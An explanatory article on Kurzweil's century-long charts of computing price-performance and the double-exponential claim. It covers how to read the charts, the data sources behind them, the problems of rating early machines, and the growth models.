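# Century-long charts of computing price-performance and the double-exponential claim

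## What does the chart show, and how is it read?

Price-performance is the computing speed that a given sum of money buys. Since the late 1990s, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has published charts of it that run from the census machines of the 1890s to the computers of the day. On these charts, the computing speed that a dollar buys keeps doubling through two world wars, the Great Depression and several complete changes of technology. Kurzweil concludes that growth has been exponential for a century, meaning growth by about the same percentage every year. He also concludes that the percentage has itself been rising exponentially, which is the double-exponential claim.

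Others have extended the chart, including the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who has redrawn it several times with newer machines. In steve.blog's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he called it the most important chart in the technology business.

### What is on the chart

The best-known version of the chart, titled *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, is in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis is time, and the vertical axis is calculations per second per $1,000. Each dot shows one machine's speed divided by its price. The dots climb from the bottom left to the top right, with some scatter. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes the same exercise as covering 49 famous calculators and computers from the entire twentieth century.

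The $1,000 is only a unit. Many early machines cost far more than that, and nobody could buy just $1,000 worth of one. Some versions of the chart use a single dollar, which moves every dot down by a factor of a thousand but doesn't change the shape.

The prices are in constant dollars, adjusted for general inflation so that a dollar represents the same purchasing power in 1940 and 2000. Jurvetson describes each dot as the frontier of its day. In steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), he adds that thousands of invisible dots lie below the line, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. The chart therefore shows the best value available at the time, and the average computer of any year would sit lower.

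### The five technologies

Kurzweil divides the century into five technologies, which he calls paradigms.

The first is electromechanical, meaning that electric current drives moving parts, such as counters that advance one step at a time. Herman Hollerith's tabulator counted the punched cards of the 1890 United States census this way, using mercury switches and relays, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *A Brief History of Computing, starting in 150 BC*.

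The second group of machines calculates with networks of relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens or closes. Konrad Zuse built one such machine, the Z3, in Germany in 1941 from scavenged telephone relays. The boundary with the first group is loose because relays are also electromechanical.

The vacuum tube came third. It controls a stream of electrons inside a sealed glass tube, so no mechanical parts have to move, and it switches in microseconds, while a relay needs milliseconds. The UNIVAC computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952 ran on vacuum tubes.

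The transistor is a small piece of solid semiconductor that does the same job as the vacuum tube. The IBM 7094 was a transistor computer from the 1960s. Kurzweil shared one with the other students at MIT, and it took up half a building.

The fifth technology, the integrated circuit, puts many transistors on one chip. Kurzweil's example is the personal computer on which he dictated his 2001 essay.

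According to Kurzweil, each of these technologies follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, which is about when the next technology takes over. He therefore sees the long upward line on the chart as a chain of shorter curves, and expects it to outlast any one of them.

### Reading the vertical axis

The chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Kurzweil explained in Partisan Review (2000) that each line up the chart multiplies the calculations by one hundred. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, fitting in a computer from 2000 would leave every machine from the first half of the century too close to the bottom to tell apart.

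A made-up example shows how to calculate a doubling time from two dots. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and does 100 calculations a second, or 10 calculations per second per $1,000. Twenty years later, a machine costs $1,000 and does 10,000 calculations a second, so the figure has risen to 10,000. This is a thousandfold gain, because the newer machine is a hundred times faster and costs a tenth as much. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), so over twenty years the doubling time is about two years. On Kurzweil's chart, the second dot would be one and a half lines above the first.

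Ignoring inflation makes progress look slightly slower than it was. If general prices doubled over those twenty years, the later machine's $1,000 is worth $500 in the earlier money. The true gain is then two-thousandfold, or eleven doublings, and the doubling time falls to about 1.8 years.

The compressed scale also makes large differences between machines look small. A machine whose dot sits below its neighbors by half the space between gridlines gave one-tenth as much computing for the money.

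### Straight lines and bends

A straight line on a logarithmic axis means a constant rate of growth, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains for a similar graph. The doubling time is the same along the whole line. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking.

If the made-up example continues for another twenty years and $1,000 then buys 10 million calculations a second, the gain is again a thousandfold, and the three dots lie on a straight line. If it buys 10 billion, the gain is a millionfold, or one doubling every year, and the second stretch of the line is twice as steep as the first. If it buys only 320,000, price-performance has still improved 32-fold, but the doubling time has lengthened to four years and the second stretch is half as steep as the first.

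Kurzweil reports that he expected a straight line and "didn't get" one. By his figures, computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing in 2001. The dots take about twenty years to rise from one hundredfold line to the next at the first rate, about thirteen at the second, and less than seven at the third.

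The same check needs only a few figures. The University of North Dakota's *Technologies for Processors and Memory* gives the relative performance per unit cost of computer technologies at five dates, from 1 for the vacuum tube in 1951 to 500 billion for the chips of 2020. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the following ratios.

| Period | Gain in price-performance | Doublings | Doubling time |
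|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1965 | 35 times | 5.1 | 2.7 years |
| 1965–1975 | 26 times | 4.7 | 2.1 years |
| 1975–1995 | 2,700 times | 11.4 | 1.8 years |
| 1995–2020 | 208,000 times | 17.7 | 1.4 years |

The doubling time gets shorter in every row, so a plot of these figures would bend upward. Five round numbers are too few to show whether the rate rose smoothly or in a few jumps, and they depend on which machine is chosen to represent each technology.

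A line that curves throughout has a different doubling time at each date. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the discussion forum *LessWrong*, fits a curve to Kurzweil's plot by eye and gets a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023, when other recent analyses had found two to three years. By the post's rough estimate, computing would become about ten times cheaper by 2030 if the line is straight and about a thousand times cheaper if it curves.

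One of Kurzweil's own forecasts depends on the bend in the same way. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared the IBM 7094 of his student days with a mobile phone, which he said was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. That is a billionfold gain per dollar, or thirty doublings. Kurzweil entered MIT in 1965, so the doublings took about 44 years, or roughly a year and a half each. He then predicted another billionfold gain within 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. At the earlier average pace, the second billionfold gain would arrive in the early 2050s instead of by 2034.

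### How this differs from Moore's law

People often call the chart "Moore's law", and Jurvetson does so himself, but Moore's law is narrower and much younger. It says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He published the work in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). At that time, the cost per component was lowest with about 50 components on a circuit. Moore noted that this number had been doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Jurvetson points out that Moore never gave the 18-month figure often attributed to him.

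Moore's law therefore concerns only integrated circuits, the fifth of Kurzweil's technologies, and not relays or vacuum tubes. It also counts the components on a chip, whereas the chart measures computing speed per dollar. In Moore's count, cost only determines which chip to consider, and speed plays no part. Buyers of computing care about both cost and speed, and Jurvetson remarks that chip companies' customers do not buy transistors.

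Transistor counts and price-performance can grow at different rates even while chips are the only technology in use. Kurzweil explains that when transistors shrink, twice as many fit on a chip, and the circuits also run about twice as fast because the electrons have less distance to travel. Together, these changes quadruple computing power every two years, which is one doubling a year. Better design adds to this, for example by letting a processor start one instruction before it has finished the last. But if transistors keep shrinking and stop getting faster, the transistor count can stay on schedule while price-performance falls behind. A graph of transistor counts therefore cannot confirm or refute a claim about calculations per dollar.

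### Two claims in one picture

The weaker claim is that price-performance has grown exponentially for about a century, across changes of technology. To support it the dots need only climb steadily, with no long flat stretch. It would still be a striking fact if the line were perfectly straight. Jurvetson's 2024 version covers 128 years and an improvement of 10²¹ times, a one followed by 21 zeros, which works out at seventy doublings averaging 22 months each. (The last dot on it is a prediction for 2026, for a chip that did not yet exist in that form.)

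The stronger claim is that the rate of growth has itself risen exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil's appendix to the 2005 book, defines this as growth in which "the exponent" is "itself growing exponentially". Jurvetson's total can't test this claim, because a straight line and a curved one can start and finish at the same two points. Only the line's shape between those points can show whether the rate rose.

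Even a clear bend would not show that the growth rate is rising exponentially, which requires it to rise by the same percentage each year. The North Dakota figures, taken at face value, do not quite fit this pattern. The number of doublings per year grows by about 2 percent annually between the first two periods and by about 1 percent between the last two. A single step from one steady rate to a faster one would also leave a bend, and scattered dots could easily make that bend look like a smooth curve.

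Writers tend to switch between the two claims. Jurvetson's 2009 page describes the chart as a double exponential and, a few paragraphs later, lists computation among the capabilities that tend to follow "a pure exponential". Kurzweil's description has also changed. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 book, presents a new chart for 1939 to 2023 and calls the trend exponential growth, "shown as a roughly straight line". He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, compared with one year in 2001.

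## Who made the chart, and how did they measure the old machines?

Most of the charts trace back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who rated machines ranging from mechanical calculators to personal computers and published the results in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). Kurzweil and Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, both used Moravec's data, and Jurvetson then built on Kurzweil's chart. Because the charts share so much data, their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate surveys would be.

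### The versions

Moravec wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough to do what a brain does. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) plotted the price of a single transistor since the early 1950s and found a "remarkably stable evolution". Adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, the price fell tenfold every five years, so value doubled every year and a half. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as cheap processors spread to stoves, washing machines and cars, and then to return to the usual tenfold every five years.

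By the late 1990s, Moravec was plotting whole computers and had found that the trend was curved. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) charts 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 by the number of MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, in $1,000 of computer. The caption puts the gain from 1900 to 1940 at a thousandfold over manual methods and the gain from 1940 to 1980 at a millionfold, which works out to one doubling every four years and then one every two years. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives doubling times of 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), a journal article, extrapolates past trends to estimate when computers would be powerful enough to match the human brain.

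Gray showed a similar chart in the lecture that accompanied the 1998 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, credits the data to Moravec, with corrections from the computer designer Gordon Bell. The measure came from Larry Roberts, a pioneer of computer networks, who had noticed in 1969 that it was doubling about every 18 months:

performance/price = (operations per second × bits per operation) ÷ system price for three years

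Gray saw three growth curves rather than one smooth curve. Price-performance doubled every seven years before transistors, from 1890 to 1960. It doubled every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year from 1985.

Kurzweil published versions of the chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the 2001 essay and the 2005 book. The source list for *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* includes Moravec's online data file and *Mind Children*. The rest are online timelines, computer magazines, a 1961 history of the US Army's ordnance computers and several general histories of computing. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, which extends the curve into the future, has the same source list. Kurzweil's 2024 chart starts in 1939, which leaves out the tabulators and desk calculators of the early century. Gray found the slowest growth in those years, so dropping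 them would tend to straighten the line.

Jurvetson updated the chart with Kurzweil's permission. One of his updates, *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), added two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, and described the frontier as moving from general processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for neural networks.

These authors agree fairly well about the years after 1950 but not about the years before. Kurzweil has price-performance doubling every three years early in the century, Moravec's thousandfold gain implies every four years, and Gray says every seven. These figures imply a threefold, fourfold or sevenfold acceleration, respectively, up to the late 1990s. Much of the disagreement concerns a few machines that few people bought and whose speed is hard to compare with a computer's.

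### Gray's totals do not match his doubling times

Gray also says that computation had become a trillion times cheaper since 1899 and 10 million times cheaper since 1950. The three doubling times imply different totals.

Gray's first two periods overlap, so the total gain depends on when the faster rate begins. If it begins in 1960, there are about nine doublings from 1899 to 1960, eleven from 1960 to 1985 and fourteen from 1985 to 1999, for a total gain of about 13 billionfold. If it begins in 1955, the total is about 35 billionfold. A trillionfold gain needs forty doublings, and these calculations give only 34 or 35.

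The text of the lecture offers a partial explanation, because it ends the seven-year period in 1945, while the chart's caption ends it in 1960. Switching to the 2.3-year rate in 1945 gives 38 doublings, or about 270 billionfold, which is within a factor of four of Gray's trillion. The rest could be a jump between the curves. If the first electronic computers were several times better value than the older trend predicted, that gain would count toward the total but wouldn't appear in any of the three doubling times. Gray doesn't say whether this happened.

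Gray's total for the period since 1950, by contrast, is too low. If price-performance doubled every 2.3 years until 1985 and every year after that, computation should have become about 620 million times cheaper, but Gray's figure is 10 million.

Taken at face value, the totals give a different history, in which the line is straight for ninety years and then suddenly steepens. A trillionfold gain since 1899 and a 10-millionfold gain since 1950 leave a 100,000-fold gain for the first half of the century, or one doubling every three years. Gray adds that computers became a thousand times cheaper in the final decade alone, which leaves a 10,000-fold gain between 1950 and 1989, again one doubling about every three years.

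Three round numbers are too little evidence for a firm conclusion. If the gain since 1950 were 100 million instead of 10 million, the doubling time would be 3.8 years before 1950 and 2.3 years from 1950 to 1989, and the earlier acceleration would reappear. A factor of ten is enough to create or remove a bend, and differences that large are common in this data.

Software may also complicate the one-year doubling. Gray attributes the recent stretch of the chart to cheaper systems and faster machines. But when he discusses large database systems in the same lecture, he splits a yearly doubling since 1985 into 60 percent annual improvement from hardware and 40 percent from software. An improvement of 60 percent a year is a doubling about every 18 months. Two years earlier, in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) had given the same doubling time for processor speed.

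### Rating a single machine

Old computers did not run the same programs as new ones, so no common test exists. Someone has to calculate each machine's speed from its specifications.

Moravec's 1976 essay works through the example of the PDP-10 model KA, then the standard computer in artificial intelligence research. The method is based on how many different states the machine could move to in one step. The more possible states there are, the more information each step produces.

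1. In about one microsecond, the PDP-10 carries out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast storage slots for intermediate results) and one of 2^18 memory locations.
2. Multiplying these gives 2^27 possible steps. The logarithm to base 2 is 27, so each step produces 27 bits of information.
3. At a million steps a second, the rating is 27 million bits per second.
4. Different instructions often lead to the same result, which lowers the figure, while data arriving from disks raises it slightly. Moravec's net rating is 8.5 million bits per second.
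5. The memory holds 2^18 words of 36 bits, or 9.4 million bits. At full effectiveness the machine would run for 1.1 seconds before reaching a state that it could have reached more quickly by another route.
6. A new PDP-10 cost about half a million dollars, so $1,000 bought about 17,000 bits per second.

Other measures give the same computer different scores. A simple count of instructions gives 2,000 per second per $1,000. Roberts's measure multiplies this by the 36-bit word length, which gives 72,000 bits per second per $1,000. The choice of measure affects the shape of a chart because the ratios between measures change with a machine's design. Roberts's measure counts an 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one, so the move from 8-bit to 32-bit microprocessors adds two doublings that a plain count of operations would miss. It would also give lower scores to today's AI chips, which often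 work with very short numbers.

The result also depends on which operations are counted. The EDVAC, an American vacuum-tube computer that came into use in the early 1950s, needed 864 microseconds to add two numbers and 2,880 to multiply them, so it could do about 1,160 additions or 350 multiplications a second. A program with seven additions for every multiplication would average 1,116 microseconds per operation, or about 900 operations a second. One table of old computers lists a price of roughly $487,000 for the EDVAC's predecessor, the ENIAC. At that price, the EDVAC would perform 1.8 operations per second per $1,000 on this mix, 2.4 on additions alone, and 0.7 on multiplications alone.

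The gap between rated speed and useful speed is larger. Moravec's PDP-10 could handle at most about 10 million bits a second. Sharing the machine left each user with about a million. Writing in a convenient programming language cut that by another factor of ten, and running the program through an interpreter, which translates it line by line, could bring it down to 10,000. The charts use a number close to the highest of these figures. Someone who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a personal computer gained more than the charts show, because they no longer had to share the machine.

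Manufacturers' ratings could also overstate a machine's speed. In the discussion under *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023), a former user says the usual rating of one MIPS for the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer, was a gross overestimate. The same user remembers computers getting cheaper but not faster in the ten years before good workstations arrived.

Early machines also often broke down. According to another comment there, vacuum-tube computers such as the ENIAC worked 50 to 60 percent of the day. Gray puts availability in the 1950s at 90 percent, against 99.99 percent for well-managed systems in 1999. Even the lower estimate would only halve the score of the early electronic machines, a difference of one doubling on a chart that covers about forty.

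### Which machines get a dot

Moravec plotted 150 machines and Kurzweil 49, which are small numbers for a century. Far more data exists for some periods. Kenneth Knight, who studied computer performance in the 1960s, collected speeds and costs for 225 computers available between 1944 and 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967, according to *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). That is almost six times as many machines as Kurzweil plotted for the whole century.

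With so few dots, it matters whether they show typical machines or the best of their day. Either choice can give a fair slope if the author applies it throughout, but mixing them distorts the slope. Suppose that value doubles every two years and that the best machines are ten times better value than typical ones. A chart that compared a typical machine from 1950 with the best machine of 1970 would show a ten-thousandfold gain instead of the true thousandfold, and value would appear to double every year and a half.

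Something like this can happen unintentionally. The few machines that historians remember from the 1940s are famous for being first or for their part in the war, not for being good value. The machines of the 1990s were commercial products that had to compete on price. Moravec's dots are less spread out in the 1990s, and he suggests this is because competition was driving poor machines out of the market more quickly. If the worst machines disappear, the average dot rises even if the best machines improve no faster than before.

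Jurvetson's rule of plotting only the frontier avoids some of this trouble but creates another problem, because the frontier keeps moving to more specialized hardware. A chip designed for neural networks can be excellent value for that work and of little use for running a payroll, while a 1960s mainframe had to do both.

The first dot on Kurzweil's 1999 chart, placed at 1900, is the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. Babbage never built it, as the economist William Nordhaus notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, so its speed and price are estimates for a machine that nobody could have bought in 1900. According to Gray, computers with the power Babbage had imagined arrived in about 1955. An error in the first dot also distorts the curve more than an error in the middle would, because the points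 at the ends have the most influence on the fit. Placing the dot too high would flatten the early part of the curve and exaggerate the later acceleration, and placing it too low would do the opposite.

### What did a machine cost?

Many early computers had no market price. Harvard University and the US Army each had a machine built for their own use, so the chart-maker has to use the project's cost in place of a price. *CPU performance*, an online table of historical computers, lists the Harvard Mark I of 1944 at $442,686 and the ENIAC of 1945 at $487,000, and rates the ENIAC at well over a hundred times the Mark I's performance. Anyone drawing a line through the 1940s therefore has to decide how to treat a jump of about seven doublings in one year, which occurred mostly because the ENIAC used vacuum tubes and the Mark I used moving parts.

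The cost of a one-off machine also includes the cost of designing it. A second ENIAC would have cost less than the first, and if a thousand had been built, each would have cost much less still. Later computers spread their design costs over many buyers, so some of the improvement between the 1940s and the 1960s came from the shift from prototypes to products.

Commercial customers of the 1950s and 1960s mostly rented their computers, so Knight's data gives the seconds of computer time that one dollar would rent, not a purchase price. To put a rented machine on a chart of purchase prices, the chart maker must decide how many months of rent to count as the purchase price. Using 60 months instead of 36 raises the price by two-thirds, which lowers the machine's price-performance by about 0.7 of a doubling. Gray's measure uses three years. Rental figures also assume that customers use all the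 computer time they pay for, while a personal computer is idle much of the time. The charts ignore this difference and treat both machines as fully used.

The maker of a chart must also choose whether to price the processor alone or everything needed to run it. Bell and Gray report that chip density was improving by 60 percent a year in 1997. The price of a complete system also covers packaging and distribution, and it was falling by only about 20 percent a year. At that rate, a given computer drops to a tenth of its price in ten years. A chart that used complete systems for the early decades and bare chips for the recent ones would bend upward because of that switch alone.

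### From mainframes to mass-market computers

Dividing speed by price favored large computers over small ones for the first decades. In 1953 the computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's power rises with the square of its price, a rule now known as Grosch's law. Under this rule, a computer that costs twice as much is four times as fast, so it gives twice as much computing per dollar. A $5 million computer would give ten times as much computing per dollar as a $500,000 computer of the same year and technology. An author's choice of larger or smaller machines can therefore shift the chart's line by several doublings.

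In Moravec's figures from 1976, larger computers gave more computing per dollar, as Grosch's law predicts, but the advantage was smaller than the law predicts. The largest scientific computers cost about $10 million, twenty times as much as a PDP-10, and were about a hundred times as fast. They therefore gave five times the computing per dollar, rather than the twenty times that Grosch's law would have predicted.

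The same essay also records when small computers became better value than large ones. The LSI-11, a small processor, sold for under $500 in large quantities, and another $500 bought extra memory. Together they were somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 but cost $1,000 instead of half a million. This was almost 500 times better value than the PDP-10 and almost a hundred times better than the giant scientific machines. The comparison favors the LSI-11, because the PDP-10's price dates from when it was new and covered a complete system, while the $1,000 bought parts at bulk rates. But even a tenfold correction would leave the small machine well ahead.

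From then on, computers at the cheap end of the market offered the best value. Large computers increasingly consisted of many small processors, which need expensive connections. *Computer History*, a chronology of computer designs, estimates that communication between processors accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the hardware cost of the massively parallel machines of the mid-1990s. A chart that tracks the best value therefore moves from mainframes to minicomputers to personal computers, and part of its rise comes from this shift to cheaper machines.

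In Moravec's own field, artificial intelligence, price-performance rose a thousandfold through falling prices alone. According to Moravec, researchers in the mid-1960s worked on machines costing $10 million. As budgets shrank, they moved to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. The power available to one program stayed at about one MIPS throughout. The thousandfold gain amounts to one doubling every two years or so.

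The improvement is still real, because people who could never have paid for a mainframe could buy a personal computer. But the curve combines faster hardware with the growth of a mass market, which was hard to foresee. In 1975, as head of research at the computer maker Digital Equipment, Bell predicted that a $1 million shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would sell for $8,000 in 1997. Bell and Gray report that this was accurate. But Bell didn't foresee that high-volume manufacturing would push prices even lower and make it possible to sell 100 million personal computers a year.

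### The dispute with Tuomi

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi became one of the best-known critics of long computing trends. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he argued that writers had stretched Moore's observation about the cheapest way to make chips into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond Moore's assumptions. He added that the semiconductor industry had developed under very special economic conditions, and that the common versions of Moore's law did not fit the record of previous decades.

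The following year the organizers of a conference at Stanford University invited Kurzweil to defend the law of accelerating returns, his name for the general claim that technological progress speeds up. Emerson (2003) announced in *Technological Acceleration* that Kurzweil's opponents would be Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton.

Tuomi's 2002 argument has only limited force against the century-long chart, because the chart doesn't depend on transistor counts. Jurvetson goes further in *Moore Evermore in Computer History* (2015), describing Moore's observation as a by-product of a longer trend in computing power.

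But this defense makes the old machines more important. If Moore's law is only the latest stretch of a longer curve, the evidence for that curve has to come from the decades before chips, when the chart has the fewest dots and the prices are least certain. Estimates for those decades range from three years per doubling to seven. Narrowing that range would take a new survey of the early machines, with one measure of performance for all of them and a consistent rule for what each one cost.

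## What does double-exponential growth mean, and why would computing follow it?

In double-exponential growth, the number of doublings per year rises by the same percentage every year. A quantity that doubles every four years at the start might double every two years half a century later, and every year half a century after that. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, unlike in hyperbolic growth, where it reaches zero on a particular date and the quantity becomes infinite.

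### Three growth curves

In the formulas below, P is price-performance, t is time in years, e is the constant 2.718, and the other letters are fixed numbers.

- Exponential: log P = a + bt
- Double-exponential: log P = a + b·e^(ct)
- Hyperbolic: log P = a − b·log(T − t)

On a logarithmic axis, the exponential curve is a straight line and the other two bend upward. In the hyperbolic formula, T − t is the time left until date T. As T − t approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so P rises without limit.

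The next table shows a made-up example in which all three curves start with a doubling time of four years. The double-exponential curve's doubling time halves every fifty years, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 100.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 50 | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 75 | 4 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
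| 90 | 4 years | 1.1 years | 5 months |
| 99 | 4 years | 1 year | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 4 years | 1 year | infinite growth |
| 150 | 4 years | 6 months | – |

The two accelerating curves are hard to tell apart for the first fifty years, when one goes through 18 doublings and the other 17. They separate because the hyperbolic curve's doubling time halves by year 50, again by year 75, again by year 87.5, and so on. Each halving takes half as long as the one before, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before year 100.

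Ordinary exponential growth can produce ever-shorter intervals between equal steps of progress without becoming infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. At that pace, the first "twenty years' worth" of progress takes about 13 years, the next takes 7, and the two after that take 4.5 and 3.4. The intervals roughly halve at first but then shrink more slowly, so their total has no upper limit. Critics sometimes treat Kurzweil's claim as hyperbolic growth, which does become infinite at a finite date. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that the reasoning soon becomes absurd, because progress that doubles in fourteen years and then in seven would go on doubling ever faster. If each interval were half the last, growth would become infinite after 28 years.

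Kurzweil has consistently rejected the idea that growth will become infinite. His 2001 essay describes future growth rates as finite, though extraordinarily large, and his 2024 book explains that "singularity" is a metaphor.

### Kurzweil's derivation

The model in the 2001 essay has two main quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. More knowledge lets people build better computers, which help them gain still more knowledge.

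Kurzweil's 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, sets this out in a few steps.

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.
3. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows by a constant percentage a year, and so does computing power.

This is ordinary exponential growth, but Kurzweil's data showed faster growth. So he added a variable, N, for the resources the world devotes to computing, and assumed they also grow exponentially.

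4. Resources grow by a constant percentage: N = c₃e^(ct).
5. Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by resources: dW/dt = c₂NV.
6. Substituting for N and V gives dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W, where k stands for c₁c₂c₃.
7. Dividing by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is k·e^(ct), which rises exponentially.
8. Adding up that growth over time gives log W = a + (k/c)·e^(ct), the double-exponential formula.

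The 2001 essay gets the last step wrong. Its printed solution contains (C₃^(C₆t))^(C₇t), which simplifies to C₃ raised to the power C₆C₇t². The logarithm of W therefore grows with the square of time, and the number of doublings per year rises by a fixed amount each year. This growth is superexponential but not double-exponential, which would require the number of doublings per year to rise by a fixed percentage. The appendix corrects the mistake.

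It matters that resources raise the growth rate in step 5, because combining two steady exponential trends only produces a faster exponential. If chips become twice as fast every two years and their prices halve every two years, price-performance doubles every year. On a log scale, the line is steeper but still straight, and it bends only if one trend speeds up the other. In the discussion of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a *LessWrong* post that fitted a curve to Kurzweil's plot by eye, the author suggests that an economic exponential inside a technological one easily produces a superexponential trend, but simply combining the two does not.

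### What the model takes for granted

Kurzweil calls the first step conservative because independent innovations, such as a better circuit and a better processor design, multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. But the more generous version in the appendix doesn't give a double exponential either. It uses a growth rate of C^W, in which each addition to knowledge multiplies the pace of discovery, so knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.

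The argument depends mostly on the second step. It implies that a given amount of computing power adds as much knowledge in 2000 as in 1950, however much designers already know. Knowledge might instead grow at a rate proportional to W^a, where a is below 1 if discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. With a below 1 and constant resources, growth is slower than exponential. If a is 0.5, each doubling of knowledge eventually takes about 1.4 times as long as the previous one.

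Growing resources can only partly make up for this. If they increase by 10 percent a year and a is 0.5, knowledge eventually grows by 21 percent a year, which is an ordinary exponential. So when budgets rise at a steady rate, even a slight tendency for discoveries to get harder removes the second exponential in the long run.

If a is above 1, growth is hyperbolic even with constant resources. Kurzweil also works through this case in the appendix, noting that "even the modest" dW/dt = W² reaches infinity. He rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The model therefore works only if a is exactly 1.

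The equations also differ from Kurzweil's explanation in words. In the 2001 essay, he writes that people devote more resources to computing because it has become more cost-effective, but in the equations, resources grow on a fixed schedule regardless of price-performance. If resources instead rose in proportion to price-performance, as his explanation implies when taken literally, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W². That is the hyperbolic case again, which leads to the infinity he rejects.

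The equations also leave out the S-curves. They describe a single smooth process without separate technologies, and they don't explain why a new technology should arrive just as an old one runs out. The feedback from computers to computer design is hard to apply to the first decades of the century, when engineers designed relay machines and tabulators without computers.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives double-exponential growth without assuming that budgets grow. He argues that each user of a network with n users gets value proportional to log n, so the whole network is worth about n·log n. He thinks Ethernet inventor Bob Metcalfe's more familiar estimate of n² is too high, since the internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. Adding a similar term to the growth of knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W·log W, whose solution is also double-exponential.

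In this version the growth rate rises because knowledge has grown, while in the main model it rises because people spend more. Both produce the same kind of curve, so even a perfect fit to a price-performance chart would not show which mechanism was at work.

### The formula and its doubling times

Kurzweil fitted the curve to twentieth-century machines and published the result in both the essay and the appendix:

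calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The −11 sets a floor of 10⁻¹¹, which the curve approaches if extended far into the past. The curve is 6 powers of ten above the floor in 1900 and 20.4 powers above it in 2000. That distance grows 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year. The number of doublings per year grows at the same rate, so the doubling time halves about every 57 years.

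| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1925 | 0.0014 | 3.0 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 1975 | 10,500 | 1.6 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 years |

The value for 1900 means that $1,000 of machinery did one calculation in about 28 hours.

These doubling times mostly agree with Kurzweil's summary of three years, then two, then one. The formula gives an average doubling time of 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950 and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966. But it gives 1.2 years for 2001 and doesn't reach one year until 2015.

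In a 2009 summary on steve.blog, Jurvetson extended the period of fast growth further, describing price-performance as doubling every year for the previous thirty years. That would be a billionfold gain, while Kurzweil's formula gives about ten millionfold for the same period. The curve in the *LessWrong* post is much closer to the formula, with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 compared with the formula's 0.91.

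The formula's forecasts depend heavily on the floor, which Kurzweil does not explain. The following table keeps the values for 1900 and 2000 and changes only the floor.

| Floor | Value in 1950 | Doubling time in 2000 | Value in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.17 | 1.0 years | 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻¹¹ (Kurzweil) | 1.2 | 1.2 years | 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10 | 1.5 years | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| None (straight line) | 160 | 2.1 years | 5 × 10¹² |

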